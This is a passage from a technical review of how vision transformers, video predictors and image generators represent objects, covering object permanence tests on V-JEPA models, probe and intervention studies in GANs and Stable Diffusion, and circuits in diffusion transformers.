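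SPOT, a slot model built on DINO's features, scored 0.356 on the same photographs. The fairer comparison is with requests from DINO itself, which scored 0.398, a much smaller lead. On all 5,000 COCO validation photographs, requests still separated individual objects better than SPOT, but SPOT's outlines matched the objects more closely. Requests also split the background into many groups. The researchers used labelled photographs to choose how similar two requests had to be to share a group.

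The low score of the final patch vectors is consistent with the claim in *CoViT* (2026) that vision transformers often confuse different objects of the same category. *CoViT* trains a network further, using the network's own attention maps and patch similarities to decide which patch vectors to make more similar and which to make less similar. This improved object detection and segmentation without extra labels, as one would expect if the attention already distinguished individual objects to some extent.

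Geusen and Konukoglu found that training can make this information much easier to use. They trained transformers on COCO photographs and object outlines, with an added loss that separates the objects within an image. The FG-ARI from clustering final patch vectors rose from 0.312 to 0.409. The AUC of a trained probe on same-category pairs rose much less, from 0.822 to 0.851. Most of the information available to the probe was apparently present before this training, in a form that clustering couldn't use.

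### Identical shapes and continuous outlines

Earlier layers could use the edges of objects to work out which patches belong together, since an outline that continues from one patch into the next usually belongs to a single object. Tartaglini and Lepori repeated their blob test on the same photograph-trained networks, using pairs of identical open curves 6 pixels thick. The probes were 87% to 97% accurate on intact curves. Scrambling the patches lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points, compared with 6 to 12 for blobs. Continuity seems to matter more for thin lines, perhaps because their patches otherwise have less in common.

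Accuracy on the scrambled drawings was still between 75% and 87%, which is 25 to 37 points above the 50.1% from a constant answer. For DINOv2, about three quarters of the improvement over chance on blobs remained after scrambling. The probes therefore mostly used cues other than a continuous outline, most likely location, since the two objects were identical and scrambling kept each object's patches in the area that the object had occupied. The gap between the blobs was small, but patches on their far sides were further apart than most patches on the same blob. Matching the pairs by offset, as in *Objects as Addresses*, would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from distance.

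Tartaglini and Lepori found the heads that follow outlines by sliding one patch of a blob's edge out of line and back. At each step t, they measured how much attention the neighbouring patches paid to it, then repeated the measurement with the patch rotated so that the edge could not join up:

S(t) = attention to the patch as drawn / attention to the rotated patch

Any ratio below 1 was set to 1. In the most sensitive heads, S was highest when the edge lined up exactly and fell steadily as the patch moved away. A head's scores on blobs, curves and photographed objects had an average correlation of 0.66.

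To check whether the effect was specific to the five most sensitive heads, the researchers also disabled 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. Disabling the random sets usually narrowed the gap between intact and scrambled shapes less, but the difference was clear only in certain layers, and the main comparison shows the layer with the most selective effect in each network. Some random sets may also have included heads that follow outlines, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

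Most of the outline heads are in the first four layers, while the DINOv2 head with separate addresses for individuals is in layer 10. Early heads may link patches along an edge, and later heads may use those links to direct attention to one region for each object. Neither study tested whether the two kinds of head are connected this way.

### Objects or places

Since addresses and requests both describe locations, a network that uses them might represent only places in the image and what appears there. Philosophers have debated the same question about human vision. Austen Clark argued for feature-placing, the view that vision assigns features such as red and triangular to places. *How do feature maps represent?* develops this view as an account of early vision. In *Objects, places, and perception*, Cohen (2004) replied that vision usually assigns features to objects, which themselves have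 locations.

Cohen's point means that a code can use location and still represent objects. Two identical zebras in a still image differ only in where they are, so any system that tells them apart has to use position in some way, as Li and colleagues proved for transformers. The question is whether the code represents each object as a unit. The body-part test is good evidence that it does, because patches at different places on one person share an address, while patches on someone else at the same offset usually don't. A simple map of places would give each patch its own location, with no address shared across the person.

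Cohen argues for objects partly from how people see movement. When a basketball flies towards the basket, people see one ball moving along a path, not a series of places that are orange and round in turn. People can also track up to five moving items among ten identical ones, which they couldn't do by appearance.

The moved zebra is a weaker test. The network processed the two images separately, so nothing connected the zebra in the first to the zebra in the second. The address would change in the same way if someone removed the first zebra and pasted another one in the new position. The experiment shows that the address depends on where an object is, but not that the network represents the object as the same one after it moves.

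The position codes that Assouel and colleagues found in a vision-language model look even more like codes for places, because the same average difference between two positions redirected the model regardless of which objects were there.

Cohen also argues that two objects can be in the same place. If a fine red mist and a grainy green mist fill the same space, a system that assigns features only to places can't record that the red one is fine. In an experiment Cohen cites, people could follow each of two overlaid striped patterns as their colours, stripe widths and angles changed. Goldsmith (1998) found that people generally searched more efficiently when the two features they were looking for belonged to one shape than when they belonged to different shapes in the same place. The size of this advantage depended on how easy the shapes were to tell apart and how strongly their parts grouped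 together.

There is less evidence on overlapping objects in vision transformers. *Objects as Addresses* shows a few photographs in which touching or overlapping animals have different requests, and cautions that the head may not separate every such pair. But an animal in front of another still covers its own patches, so these photographs don't show two objects in the same place. Overlapping transparent shapes would show this, but the matched test used only patches that mostly showed one object and ignored pixels where the outlines overlapped.

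Cohen accepts that early vision may assign some features to places, because it has to find edges before there are objects to assign features to. A vision transformer also starts from places, with one vector for each patch, and it keeps that grid through every layer. Each patch has only one query in a given head, so it has only one address. If a patch showed two transparent shapes, the head couldn't give each shape its own address. The network would have to use different heads for the two shapes, or separate them in some way that doesn't rely on addresses.

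## Hidden objects in video predictors

A network with object permanence continues to represent an object after it goes out of sight. No patch of the current frame shows the object, so the network has to use information from earlier frames.

Tracking differs from object permanence because a network can follow a visible ball by finding it again in each frame. A high score on tests of impossible events doesn't establish permanence either, although researchers have often used such tests to look for it. In a typical test, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. A network may respond differently to this video than to a normal one without having represented the ball while it was hidden.

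### Surprise at impossible events

The tests come from developmental psychology, where researchers measure whether infants look longer at events that should be impossible. Researchers testing a network use its prediction error as a measure of "surprise".

Early work suggested that models had to represent objects separately to pass such tests. Piloto and colleagues (2022) built PLATO, which received the outlines of objects and represented each object separately. They compared it with a model that did not, and concluded that learning physical concepts depended critically on representing objects. Physion, a benchmark by Bear and colleagues (2021), tests whether a model can predict if one object will touch another after a video stops. Models that represented objects separately generally did better on it than models that did not, but still did far worse than people.

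Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, made the case that a generic model can learn permanence. They tested V-JEPA, a masked video predictor that learned from about two million filmed videos, including sports and cooking tutorials. Its encoder E turns the visible parts of a video into feature vectors, and its predictor P estimates the features of the hidden parts. In the test, the model received the first few frames of a clip and predicted the rest:

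surprise = ‖P(E(past frames)) − E′(future frames)‖₁

E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and ‖·‖₁ measures the absolute difference between the two sets of features. Each possible video had an impossible counterpart. The model scored a point for each pair in which its average surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

The table shows the main model's scores on three benchmarks. The permanence scores come from a smaller version trained only on tutorial videos.

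| Benchmark | Videos | All tests, main model | Permanence, smaller model | Permanence, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Rendered | 98% | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | Rendered | 66% | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel | Filmed | 62% | 72.1% | 52.5% |

The untrained networks stayed close to chance on permanence, so the ability came from training. Even a model trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. Tests of how objects interact, such as collisions, were much harder, and the smaller model was not significantly better at them than an untrained network.

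Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. This is a reasonable conclusion from the IntPhys score, but two features of the test make the score weaker evidence for object permanence.

First, a model passes a comparison even if its error is only very slightly higher for the impossible video. On the permanence videos in IntPhys, the average error was about 0.57, and impossible videos raised it by only 0.008. A faint trace of the ball in the prediction could produce such a difference.

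The second is the choice of context. Garrido and colleagues selected the number of past frames that gave the best score for each property, and short contexts tended to work best. With two frames of context and 14 to predict, the ball may still be visible in the frames the model receives. They suggest that the model might do worse if the ball appeared at the start of a longer context and then went out of sight, but they didn't test this.

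### Longer occlusions and small differences in error

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Its rendered scenes look more realistic, objects stay out of sight for longer, and the camera often moves. The videos come in sets of four, in which the same event is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight on along an empty path, but not if a brick wall is in the way. A model therefore can't succeed just by having a higher prediction error for one kind of movement.

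| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | Compressed pixels | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

Even the best of several runs for each model scored close to chance on IntPhys 2. On its permanence videos, V-JEPA reached 63% with a fixed camera and 68% with a moving one, while people were right at least 99% of the time. Cosmos's high score on the original IntPhys also shows that a model can do well on that benchmark without learning to predict features.

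Trained probes give a little evidence that the models represent these events correctly even though their prediction error doesn't show it. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained linear probes to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. The probes were 57.9% accurate on V-JEPA 2's features and 49.2% on VideoMAEv2's. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe scores of roughly 55% to 68% for a range of video encoders and diffusion generators.

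Hristov and colleagues also rendered videos in which a sphere falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the platform's height or falls past it. V-JEPA 2's average error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether the movement was possible. The error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so it was lower for a sphere that fell through a solid platform than for one that landed on it.

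Another problem is that an average over the whole video includes errors unrelated to the event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) also computed a local score, which measures error only at the patches and moments where the two videos in a pair differ. They tested a small V-JEPA model, early in its training on video from cameras worn by infants, on the dataset that accompanied PLATO. The usual score was correct for 66 of 150 pairs, but the local score was wrong for 19 of these. In another 24 pairs, only the local score was correct. The two scores agreed more often later in training, but they had agreed just as often before training began, so agreement alone doesn't show that the model understands the event.

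### A direct test of permanence

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) avoided these problems by examining what a network predicts for the place where an object should be. They tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest) after its usual training on natural video.

In their rendered scenes, a ball moves in a straight line across a textured background, sometimes with moving rectangles elsewhere in the image. From a certain frame on, each scene has two versions, one in which the ball keeps moving and one in which it vanishes. The versions differ only in the strip that the ball would travel through.

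From that frame on, Xie and Alanwar removed this strip from the encoder's input, and the predictor had to fill it in. The rest of the input is the same in both versions, so any information the predictor has about the ball must come from the frames before it disappeared.

They then ran the encoder on each complete version to obtain the features of the strip with the ball, z_present, and without it, z_absent. If ẑ is the prediction, its position between the two is

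e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

A prediction that matches the version with the ball gives e = 1, one that matches the empty version gives −1, and one that is equally far from both gives 0. Xie and Alanwar call this a belief probe and count the ball as present if e is above zero. They repeated the test in 60 scenes for each step of 0.27 seconds, the time that one V-JEPA 2 feature vector covers.

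Several controls help to interpret the results:

- **No ball.** The scene never contains a ball, which shows how often the predictor adds one anyway.
- **Exit.** A ball leaves the image at the moment when the strip or a box hides its position. If the predictor still puts a ball there, it has only recorded that the scene had a ball somewhere.
- **Copy.** The features of the last visible view replace the prediction. This shows how well a model would do by simply repeating what it last received.
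- **Stationary ball.** The ball stops shortly before it disappears, so the predictor doesn't have to work out where it went.

The table shows the share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball.

| Ball | Model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | ViT-L | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving | ViT-H | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving | ViT-g | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
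| Moving | ViT-H, no ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Moving | Copy of last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| Stationary | ViT-L | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Stationary | ViT-H | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary | ViT-g | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% |
| Stationary | ViT-H, no ball | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Stationary | Copy of last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

For a moving ball, all three models switched to the empty version within one step. ViT-H had the largest drop, from 92% to 0%. The 92% is partly due to a bias toward adding a ball, since the model also added one to 30% of the scenes that never had one. A larger network didn't solve the problem, and the ball's size made little difference.

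Stationary balls lasted longer, particularly in ViT-H. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H kept them in 41% of scenes on average, compared with 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. The predictor still did worse than copying the last view, which would have kept them in nearly every scene.

Closed containers were harder still. In this test, an opaque box closes over the ball, then moves or stays in place, and later opens. If the box had moved, ViT-H predicted a ball inside at opening in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. If the box had stayed in place, the rate ranged from 3% to 17%.

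### An exception when most of the frame is hidden

The main test differs from V-JEPA 2's training, where masks hide about 90% of the image and cover the same area in every frame. Xie and Alanwar therefore also ran a version where the same block was missing from every frame and the ball moved into it. All three models still lost the ball within 0.8 seconds.

When they also removed 90% of the other patches, except those showing the ball's approach, ViT-H kept the ball in 87% to 95% of scenes until 1.1 seconds after it entered the block. Without a ball in the scene, the figure was 2% after the first step. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball almost immediately.

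Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor normally fills a gap from the patches around it at the same moment, and uses earlier frames only when those patches are missing. In another experiment that supports this, they left the last four frames complete, so that the ball was visible again at the end. This affected the prediction only in the step next to the visible frames, where the share of scenes with a ball rose from 0% to only 15%. The explanation is uncertain, because further training with the same kind of mask improved permanence, as described below.

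### What the prediction loses and what remains

When the ball was in view, a linear probe on the encoder's features detected it with 100% accuracy, even when it was only a few pixels wide, so the failure is not due to an inability to recognise the ball. After a box had closed over the ball, a probe on the box's features could still detect whether there was a ball inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds.

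That second result shows that the encoder carries information about the ball forward to patches where the ball isn't visible. It doesn't show that the encoder has a lasting memory, because the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, and the patches of the closed box can receive information directly from frames where the ball was visible.

Little of this reached the predictor's output in the same form. The probe that detects a ball in the encoder's features detected one in only 2% of predictions half a second after the box closed, and in none later.

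But "lost" describes which version the prediction resembles more, and a small change can reverse that. In ViT-H, e for a moving ball fell from 0.014 to −0.030 in the first step, which cut the share of scenes from 92% to 0%. In scenes that never had a ball, e was −0.094, so the prediction for the moving ball still differed from one made without any ball.

A second measure shows the remaining trace more clearly by placing the prediction on a line from the empty version, at 0, to the version with the ball, at 1. Half a second after a moving ball disappeared, ViT-H's prediction was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 without a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. Measured from the no-ball score, the prediction therefore kept about 40% of what a copy would have kept. A new probe trained on the predictions themselves almost perfectly separated scenes that had contained a ball from those that had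 not.

So the predictor's output still carries information about the ball, though mostly not in the form the encoder uses for a visible ball. Whether this counts as object permanence depends on the definition. A system trained to detect this information could recover the ball, but one that treats the prediction as a description of the scene would not find it. The information could also help explain how ViT-H scores 84% on IntPhys, since that test requires only a small difference in error.

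### Other kinds of video predictor

Xie and Alanwar applied similar tests to two models that don't predict learned features. VideoMAE, which reconstructs the missing pixels of filmed videos, did no better than V-JEPA 2. The large version of VideoMAE reconstructed the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds and mostly failed on smaller ones.

Cosmos turns a video into a sequence of discrete codes and predicts the next ones. Xie and Alanwar measured how much higher a log-probability it gave to a ball than to an empty space when a box opened, then subtracted the same difference in the exit control. A positive result means that Cosmos predicted the ball would be in the box.

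| Box | Hidden for 1.07 s | Hidden for 2.13 s |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | +20.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | −2.7 | −10.3 |

Cosmos kept track of a ball in a stationary box but not one that a box had carried away. The second finding depends on the exit control. When Xie and Alanwar instead used scenes without a ball as the control, the moving box scored +20.1 and +18.2, which looks like memory. Cosmos apparently retained that there was a ball in the scene, but not that it was in the box.

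### What a little training changes

If the encoder already has the information, the predictor might only need to learn to use it. Xie and Alanwar left ViT-H's encoder unchanged and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. For most of this training, they hid the inside of the box from the moment it opened, so the predictor could reduce its error only by using the earlier frames.

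Afterwards, it predicted the ball in 100% of test scenes, even after nearly three seconds, and in at most 2% of the controls. The same program generated the training and test scenes, which makes this result less impressive. With filmed backgrounds, the 100% dropped to between 85% and 97%. The predictor also applied a learned rule too rigidly. In the strip test, it often kept predicting a ball for more than a second even when later frames showed that the ball was gone.

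Training on natural video also helped. ViT-L normally loses track of a moving ball as soon as it is hidden, but after 16,000 more steps with V-JEPA 2's usual type of mask, it tracked the ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. It still lost track of most stationary balls. When the training included masks that started partway through a clip, the model kept track of a stationary ball until the end of the test but tended to represent a moving one as still being where it was last visible.

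A model trained to predict features can therefore show object permanence, at least for a second or two in simple scenes. Whether it does so seems to depend on the masks and videos used in training, although Xie and Alanwar did not isolate which difference mattered.

### Benchmark scores and permanence

Training on containers raised ViT-H's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. Similar training without the container masks raised it to 94.3%, but those models still failed to keep a ball in a closed box, so a higher IntPhys score does not necessarily indicate object permanence.

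Xie and Alanwar then varied the training scenes. In one set, nothing moved. In another, every object jumped to a random position in each frame, so no object could persist from one frame to the next. They scored IntPhys once with two frames of context and once with the lowest error over several context lengths.

| Training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error | Keeps a moving ball for 1.07 s |
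|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

With two frames of context, the model trained on motionless scenes did almost as well as the best one, although it lost the moving ball in most scenes. Even training on random jumps improved the IntPhys score, so part of the gain probably comes from adapting to the look of rendered scenes. The ranking of the models also changes with the scoring method, but Xie and Alanwar's version of the second method doesn't reproduce the published V-JEPA scores, so its results are useful only for comparing these models with one another.

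The clearest mismatch comes from videos of real hands, in which Xie and Alanwar added a coin to an open palm before the hand closed. Here the encoder itself lost the coin, and a probe on the closed hand did barely better than chance. They therefore trained the encoder as well as the predictor. In the eight held-out events from one collection, the trained model always predicted a coin when the hand had closed over one. It never did so when someone had removed the coin first or there had been none, although removal could be tested in only three of the events. On IntPhys, two versions of this model scored 27% and 31%, well below chance.

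These results come mostly from one family of models and one simple renderer, and no one has yet run the two-version test on footage of real objects passing behind others. Still, they show that an IntPhys score, whether good or poor, doesn't establish whether a model has object permanence.

### Velocity and single-frame targets

To predict where a hidden ball will be, a model needs information about how fast and in which direction it was moving. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a common way of training world models leaves this information out. Their main example is the model by Maes and colleagues, whose single-frame vectors represent positions well.

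The argument is short. Let q be the positions of everything in a scene and g the process that draws the image. Without motion blur, the image depends only on q. If E is an encoder that receives one frame, its output is

z = E(g(q))

This expression doesn't include velocity. A ball moving left and a ball moving right through the same point produce the same image, and therefore the same vector. No encoder, however large, can recover velocity from that image unless position happens to determine it.

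Now suppose that a predictor receives only z and an action a. Under a squared-error loss, its best possible prediction is the average of the next vectors that could follow:

P*(z, a) = 𝔼[zₜ₊₁ | zₜ = z, aₜ = a]

If the ball is equally likely to move left or right, the model predicts something between the two outcomes. A single goal image has the same limitation, because it can't specify whether an object should stop at the goal or pass through it.

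Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simple physical simulations, using pairs of scenes that had the same first frame but opposite velocities. A predictor that received one frame made the same prediction for both scenes because its inputs were identical. A predictor that received three frames made different predictions, separated by 89% of the true distance between the two futures for a freely moving ball, 112% for a pendulum and 21% for a pole balanced on a cart.

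The limitation therefore applies to each single-frame vector, but not necessarily to the whole model. If the predictor receives several frames, it can infer velocity from the change in position, which helps it predict the next frame.

The released model by Maes and colleagues receives three frames but still failed the test in Push-T, the task with a dot and a block. It separated the two futures by less than 1% of the true distance and got the direction right 47.5% of the time. The proof doesn't explain this failure. A more likely reason is that objects in the standard version of Push-T stop almost immediately when nothing pushes them, so learning about velocity would have helped the model little in training. Zhang and colleagues turned this damping off for their test.

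They give the model a separate motion code, which it computes from the differences between successive frames' vectors, and train it to predict both codes. When the task was to reach a goal and stop there, the new model finished closer to the goal than a model that received one frame, by 55% with the pendulum and 64% with the cart.

The same proof does not apply to V-JEPA 2, because each of its feature vectors covers two frames and its encoder combines information from the whole clip. The model's failure to retain information about a moving ball must have another cause, and its failures with stationary balls can't come from a lack of velocity information.

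### Missing patches and frames

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) compared video encoders under a different kind of occlusion. It used filmed videos of people handling objects, with either a grey square moving across the image, some frames frozen or random blocks of the video blanked out. A probe then classified the action.

All four encoders were the size of ViT-L. V-JEPA 2 and the newer V-JEPA 2.1 were trained to predict features, VideoMAEv2 to predict pixels, and VideoPrism partly to match videos with text. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every level of all three kinds of occlusion. With the most blocks missing, it classified 46.1% of actions correctly, compared with 2.7% for VideoPrism.

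VideoPrism's features hardly changed, with a similarity of more than 0.98 to those of the complete video. V-JEPA 2.1's features changed more but remained more useful. A representation can therefore stay almost the same when part of a video is missing and still lose the details that a probe needs.

Alrasheed and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the encoders to control a simulated robot arm that opened drawers and closed doors. They trained an identical small predictor for each encoder. With corrupted or partly hidden images, the arm completed 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and one with VideoMAEv2.

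Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the advantage to predicting features instead of pixels. That is plausible, but the encoders also learned from different videos, and separating the two explanations would require training new models on the same data. The experiments also don't test object permanence. To recognise that someone is pushing a cup, a probe can use the hand, the visible part of the cup or the frames before and after the gap. V-JEPA 2 can therefore do well on this task even though Xie and Alanwar found that it fails to predict a ball that was visible a quarter of a second earlier.

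## Objects inside image generators and whether the generator uses them

A generator uses an object representation if changing that representation changes the object in the finished picture as predicted. Suppose a probe can read a dog's position from a generator's activations, and researchers alter those activations until the probe reads a position further left. If the generator now draws the dog further left, it uses this information; otherwise, the probe has found information that the generator doesn't use to position the dog.

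Experiments on vision transformers have come close to testing whether a model uses its object information. Shuffling DINOv2's same-object signal made segmentation worse, and editing the queries of one attention head redirected that head's attention but had little effect on later heads. Image generators suit this test better because researchers can see in the output picture what happened to the object.

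Probes show even less about a generator than about other networks. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Dissection* that a layer of an adversarial generator holds everything the later layers need to draw the picture. The layer must therefore contain information about every visible object, and the open question is what form that information takes.

### Units that add and remove objects

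Bau and colleagues studied adversarial generators trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. Each unit in these networks produces a coarse map of where in the image it is active. The researchers compared these maps with a segmentation model's labels for the objects in each generated picture. In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables of many colours and shapes, with an overlap of 0.34. Many units in the middle layers matched objects. Almost none in the first layer did, and units in the late layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

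A unit can match an object without causing the generator to draw it. So for each kind of object, the researchers searched a layer's 512 units for the 20 with the greatest effect on that object, then set those units to zero. In generated images of conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared, perhaps because the training photographs of conference rooms nearly always include them.

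Setting door units to a high value at one location could add a door to a building, with a size and style that matched the building. The same change did not add a door to the sky or a tree, so the later layers must be able to suppress the change.

These units represent kinds of object rather than individual objects. The generator uses the same 20 units for every tree, and setting them to zero across the whole image removes trees in general. Removing just one tree would require changing the units only at that tree's location. The experiments therefore don't show that the generator distinguishes two trees whose branches touch.

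### Generators with one code per object

van Steenkiste, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Object Compositionality in Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared ordinary adversarial generators with structured ones. In its simplest form, a structured generator adds up pictures from K copies of one network G, each with its own random vector:

x = G(z₁) + G(z₂) + … + G(z_K)

More elaborate versions let the vectors exchange information and drew the background separately. Nothing required each copy to draw a single object, but after training on images of three handwritten digits, each copy drew one digit. In CLEVR scenes, which often had more objects than the generator had copies, a single copy drew one to three objects.

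The researchers then gradually changed the random vectors. In most samples from the structured generator, changing one copy's vector affected only one digit. In the ordinary generator, changing the vector produced a completely different scene. They conclude that the ordinary generator mixes information about different objects.

However, they changed the input vector in a random direction, and most directions could alter the whole scene even if a few would move just one digit. Bau and colleagues had to search for the units that control an object, and found few candidates in the layer closest to the input vector. An ordinary generator may therefore mix objects in its input vector and partly separate them in its middle layers.

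### Foreground and depth in Stable Diffusion

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) combined probes and interventions in version 1 of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion generator trained on captioned images without any depth measurements. The model removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a separate autoencoder then converts into pixels.

The researchers generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. Generated pictures have no true labels, so they used the outputs of two existing models as labels. TRACER outlines the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS estimates how near each part of the picture is. They trained linear probes on 246 pictures to predict these labels from the self-attention layers at each step, and tested the probes on the other 371.

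They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient. If A is the predicted region and B the labelled one, then

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

For example, if an object covers four squares of a grid and the probe marks four squares, three of them correctly, the Dice coefficient is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A perfect match scores 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0.

| Source of the activations | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
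|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Diffusion network with random weights, best score | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The labels describe the finished picture, so probes at early steps predicted what the network would draw. In one of the paper's examples, a probe outlined the main object at step 2, when the picture still looked like noise and TRACER could not find the object in it. In another, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the picture until step 11.

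The intervention tested whether the generator uses the outline:

1. Take the outline of the main object in a finished picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The picture is 512 pixels wide.
2. Start generating the picture again from the same noise and prompt.
3. During the first five steps, pause at each self-attention layer in the second half of the network. Adjust its activations until the probe, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the shifted outline.
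4. Continue generating with the adjusted activations.
5. Run TRACER on the new picture and compare its outline with the shifted one.

Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 interventions. The median Dice coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without intervention. The baseline is this high because a large object still covers much of the same area after such a shift. A similar change to depth, made during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

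When the activations were altered, the object tended to move to the position they now encoded, even though the prompt and starting noise stayed the same. This is good evidence that the generator uses the representation. Random damage to the activations might also change the picture, but it would be unlikely to move the object towards a chosen place.

But the probe sorts pixels into only two groups, the main object and the background. If a picture shows two dogs on a lawn, the probe may put both in the main-object group, and shifting the outline would shift both dogs. A network could pass this test without representing the dogs separately.

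Chen and colleagues came closer to testing several objects by copying an object's depth values to a second place in the depth representation. A second object appeared there, and it looked further away when they increased its depth. They had to prepare each of these labels by hand, so the evidence is a few examples without an overall score.

### Boundaries between individual objects

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TRACE*, looked for individual objects in five diffusion generators. They added increasing amounts of noise to photographs and recorded the self-attention at each level, without giving the network a prompt. At low noise, attention mostly reflected categories. At higher noise, it briefly separated individual objects before turning into noise. The researchers chose the noise level at which attention changed most from the previous level.

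Positions on the same object have similar attention patterns at that level, and positions on either side of a boundary have different ones. If A(i, j) is the attention pattern of the position in row i and column j, the strength of the boundary there is

edge(i, j) = D(A(i+1, j) ‖ A(i−1, j)) + D(A(i, j+1) ‖ A(i, j−1))

where D again measures how far apart two distributions are. The method uses these edges to split or complete the outlines that an existing unsupervised method produces.

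Average precision measures how many objects a method finds with accurate outlines. On COCO photographs, the existing outlines scored 3.1 out of 100. Edges from a noise level that reflects categories raised the score only to 3.2, while edges from the chosen noise level raised it to 4.8. Much of the gain came from training the generator further to predict its own edges, which raised the score to 8.2 without using human outlines.

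The full method scored between 6.8 and 8.3 with the five generators, and between 2.6 and 4.3 with DINOv2, DINOv3 and three other networks that don't generate images. Jo and colleagues conclude that training a network to generate images produces information about individual objects that other training doesn't. But their method averages attention over heads and layers, and vision transformers carry much of this information in a few heads, so averaging could hide it. They also only read the generators' attention, so the results don't show whether the generators need these boundaries to generate images.

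*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) tested a generator's output instead. Its model, SpelkeNet, has no slots and learned from internet videos to predict how each part of an image will move. Given a still image and a specified movement at one point, called a virtual poke, the model predicted the movement everywhere else. The researchers repeated this with different pokes and grouped the pixels that tended to move together.

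If SpelkeNet treats a mug as one object, poking the handle should move the whole mug but not the table or an identical mug beside it. On a benchmark of images labelled by what would move together, SpelkeNet's groups were more accurate than those from DINO or Segment Anything, a model trained on outlines. But the poke changes the model's input, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the network represents the object.

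### How a generator places two objects

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced this process in small generators they trained from scratch. Each training image showed two coloured shapes on a grey background, with a caption such as "red square above blue circle". The models first learned to produce the right colours, then the right shapes, then the right pairing of colour and shape, and finally the right arrangement.

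In one version, each word had a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the caption. Two attention heads were mainly responsible for placing the objects. The first connected the relation word to positions in the image. For "above", its attention grew stronger towards the top, which marked where the first object should go. The second head then carried the word "square" to the marked area.

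Blocking the first head's attention to the relation word reduced the accuracy of arrangements from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's attention to the object words reduced the accuracy of shapes from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads had little effect. Adding the first head's output to plain position codes was alone enough to make the second head connect the marked positions with "square". The generator therefore uses location to link the parts of an object's description, as Qwen2-VL does when it answers questions about an image.

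Another version lacked the codes for word order, so the caption became an unordered list of words. The largest model still drew the right colours in 90% of pictures and the right shapes in 86%, but paired them correctly in only 42%, about what random pairing would give.

Wang and colleagues also used T5, a pretrained text encoder that mixes information from the whole caption into each word's vector. The vector for the second shape's word carried much of the information about the arrangement. When they replaced the part of it that stood for "lower left" with the part for "lower right", the objects moved to match and kept their shapes and colours. But this method of placing objects was fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the accuracy of arrangements from 81% to 50%, even though accuracy in pairing colours with shapes rose from 82% to 89%.

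*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tests whether a generator draws each object independently. At each step, a diffusion network estimates how every pixel should change to make the picture more probable. If the network draws objects independently, its estimate for a pixel should depend only on nearby pixels and the object requested at that location.

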